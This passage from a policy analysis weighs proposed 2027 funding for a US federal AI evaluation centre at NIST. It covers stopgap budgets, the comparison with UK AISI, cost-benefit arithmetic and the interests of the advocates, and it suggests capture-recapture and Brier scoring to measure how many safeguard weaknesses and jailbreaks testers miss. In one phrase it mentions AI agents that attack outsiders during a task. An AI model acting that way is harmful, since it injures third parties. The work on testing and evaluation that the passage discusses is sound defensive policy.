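None of these plans for 2027 is law. On 1 September, the House cleared a stopgap that runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such stopgaps, called continuing resolutions, keep agencies running at existing funding levels. At $10 million a year, the centre would receive about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).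 That would leave the centre without its increase for about half the fiscal year, unless Congress wrote an exception for it.

### The British comparison

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI, which is consistent with the £100 million the British government announced in 2023 because that was an initial investment, not a yearly budget. By the AP's ratio, the centre would have about a third of the British budget if Congress granted the administration's request, a quarter if it received $20 million, and somewhat more than the British budget if it received $100 million.

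The ratio overstates how far the United States as a whole lags. NIST's other AI work gets at least $45 million, some of it for measurement research, and the NSA and other agencies fund their own work on classified benchmarks. The ratio is a fairer measure of what the centre can do alone. UK AISI has tracked trends over several years, searched repeatedly for universal jailbreaks and investigated its own testing incident in depth. A team with an eighth of the money would have to give up at least some of that work.

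### Is the cost small beside the benefit?

Ten million dollars is very little by the industry's standards. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. But even a small cost isn't worth paying if it achieves nothing, so supporting the premise also requires an estimate of the benefit.

The simplest estimate asks how much harm the extra money would have to prevent. If D is the yearly damage from failures and misuse of advanced AI, and r the share of it that better evaluation prevents, the centre's extra $16 million pays for itself when

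r × D > $16 million

Better evaluation would have to prevent 0.8% of the damage if the damage came to $2 billion a year, or 8% if it came to $200 million. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the damage or the share that better evaluation would prevent. The formula can also justify almost any programme, even a useless one, if the imagined disaster is large enough.

Some benefits of evaluation don't depend on averting a disaster. An agency that buys the right model for its work saves money, and a sound test can spare a harmless model from restrictions. The export controls on Anthropic's models cut customers off from products they were paying for, and a more reliable assessment would have been valuable whether or not it supported the controls. The premise is therefore plausible for budgets of the size discussed, but it depends on more money producing better evaluations.

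### Should regulators get the money instead?

A different objection is that the United States has too little enforcement, and that another test report changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. Unlike bank examiners, the centre's staff must be invited in, and under the Senate bill they would still rely on public or "voluntarily provided" information. On this view, the next $16 million would do more good at the agencies that oversee banks, employers and medical devices.

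The objection is strongest for harms that people already know how to measure. With biased hiring software, the main need is for someone with the power to demand a test and act on the result. For newer dangers, such as AI agents that attack outsiders during a task, regulators would first need a way to measure them. If a dozen agencies divided the $16 million, each would get about $1.3 million, enough for a handful of specialists. The agencies might all develop much the same method, which is the same public-goods problem that arises among companies.

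The Senate bill would partly address this by having the centre produce resources that federal agencies can use for their own evaluations. It would also give the centre 16 other functions, including listing occupations that need AI training and examining how the government could use AI against fraud. With $20 million for 17 functions, the centre might do few of them well, so Congress could weaken it while raising its budget.

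### Who wants more funding

The administration, both political parties and the industry support a larger budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The company could benefit because it gets free specialist testing, and a respected federal tester would strengthen its case for a single national standard. Its support is still some evidence that the testing is useful, since a company that found it worthless would have little reason to want more.

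On 21 April 2026, 26 organisations asked the leaders of the House appropriators for more funding for NIST and the centre. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, describes NIST as a "trusted and impartial leader". The signatories argued that measurement would build public trust in AI and help keep America ahead, and that federal AI rules would need sound tests first. They asked Congress to raise the 2026 amounts but didn't suggest a figure.

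Many of these organisations have something to gain. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, could win research grants. Trustible sells software for managing AI risks, and ForHumanity develops criteria for AI audits, so both would probably find more work if NIST's guidance became more detailed. Workday, which sells hiring software, might prefer voluntary federal guidance to a different law in each state. Advocacy groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have less obvious financial interests but would gain evidence for the policies they favour.

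None of the largest AI developers signed, although the Software & Information Industry Association did. The range of signatories makes it unlikely that the request serves only one interest. The request was also easy to agree on, because a bigger measurement budget places no duty on the signatories and taxpayers, who would pay for it, had no particular reason to write a letter of their own.

The proposed funding matches only part of what NAIAC recommended. Of the $16 million increase, NIST would spend about $5.1 million on salaries and benefits and $3 million on research contracts, but only $0.8 million on grants. Most of the increase would build a faster testing team inside the centre, with $11 million for rapid tests of new models. NAIAC had wanted a broad research base across several agencies, including the National Science Foundation, with a particular focus on effects on society. For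 2027, the administration proposed a 31% cut to the group of science agencies that includes the foundation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The Senate committee would instead give the foundation $8.8 billion, about the same as in 2026.

### How to tell whether more money helps

NIST proposes to judge the funding increase by counting reports. With the money, the centre would publish eight rapid evaluations of leading models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five.

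| | Centre's budget | Reports in 2027 | Budget per report | Reports in 2029 | Budget per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | $27 million | 8 | $3.4 million | 12 | $2.3 million |
| Without it | $11 million | 4 | $2.8 million | 5 | $2.2 million |

The centre does much besides writing reports, so these figures aren't the actual cost of a report, and the 2029 columns are based on an unchanged budget. Even so, NIST evidently doesn't expect a larger centre to produce reports more cheaply. The count also doesn't measure whether reports are right. Staff could meet the target with twelve thin assessments, or miss it by spending six months on an important one. The target does at least give NIST a reason to publish, which matters after the pause in June.

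A better measure would show how much the testers miss. Biologists have a method for counting fish in a lake that they can't drain, and evaluators could borrow it. Suppose two teams separately look for ways past a system's safeguards. Team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, of which 10 are the same. Team A has found two-thirds of team B's list. If it has also found two-thirds of everything there is to find, the total is about

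20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain. The centre could repeat this on similar systems with larger and smaller budgets. If doubling the budget cut the estimate of missed weaknesses from five to one, officials would know roughly what the extra money had achieved. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the estimate will be too low, but comparing budgets could still be informative.

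Before a model's release, the centre could also write down the probability of specific events, such as someone publishing a working universal jailbreak within 90 days. Afterwards it would score itself with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability it gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the centre's score didn't improve as its budget grew, the extra tests would be adding little to what officials could already predict.

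Comparing the American and British institutes is a less reliable way to judge the effect of funding. UK AISI has had more money, but also steadier leadership and more freedom to publish, so nobody could say which of these explains the difference in their results.

This kind of checking needn't cost much. Five per cent of a $28 million budget would be $1.4 million a year. The Senate bill comes closest to requiring it, because it would make testing "the efficacy of existing metrics and evaluations" one of the centre's functions. NIST's 2027 request for the centre still uses the number of reports as its performance target.
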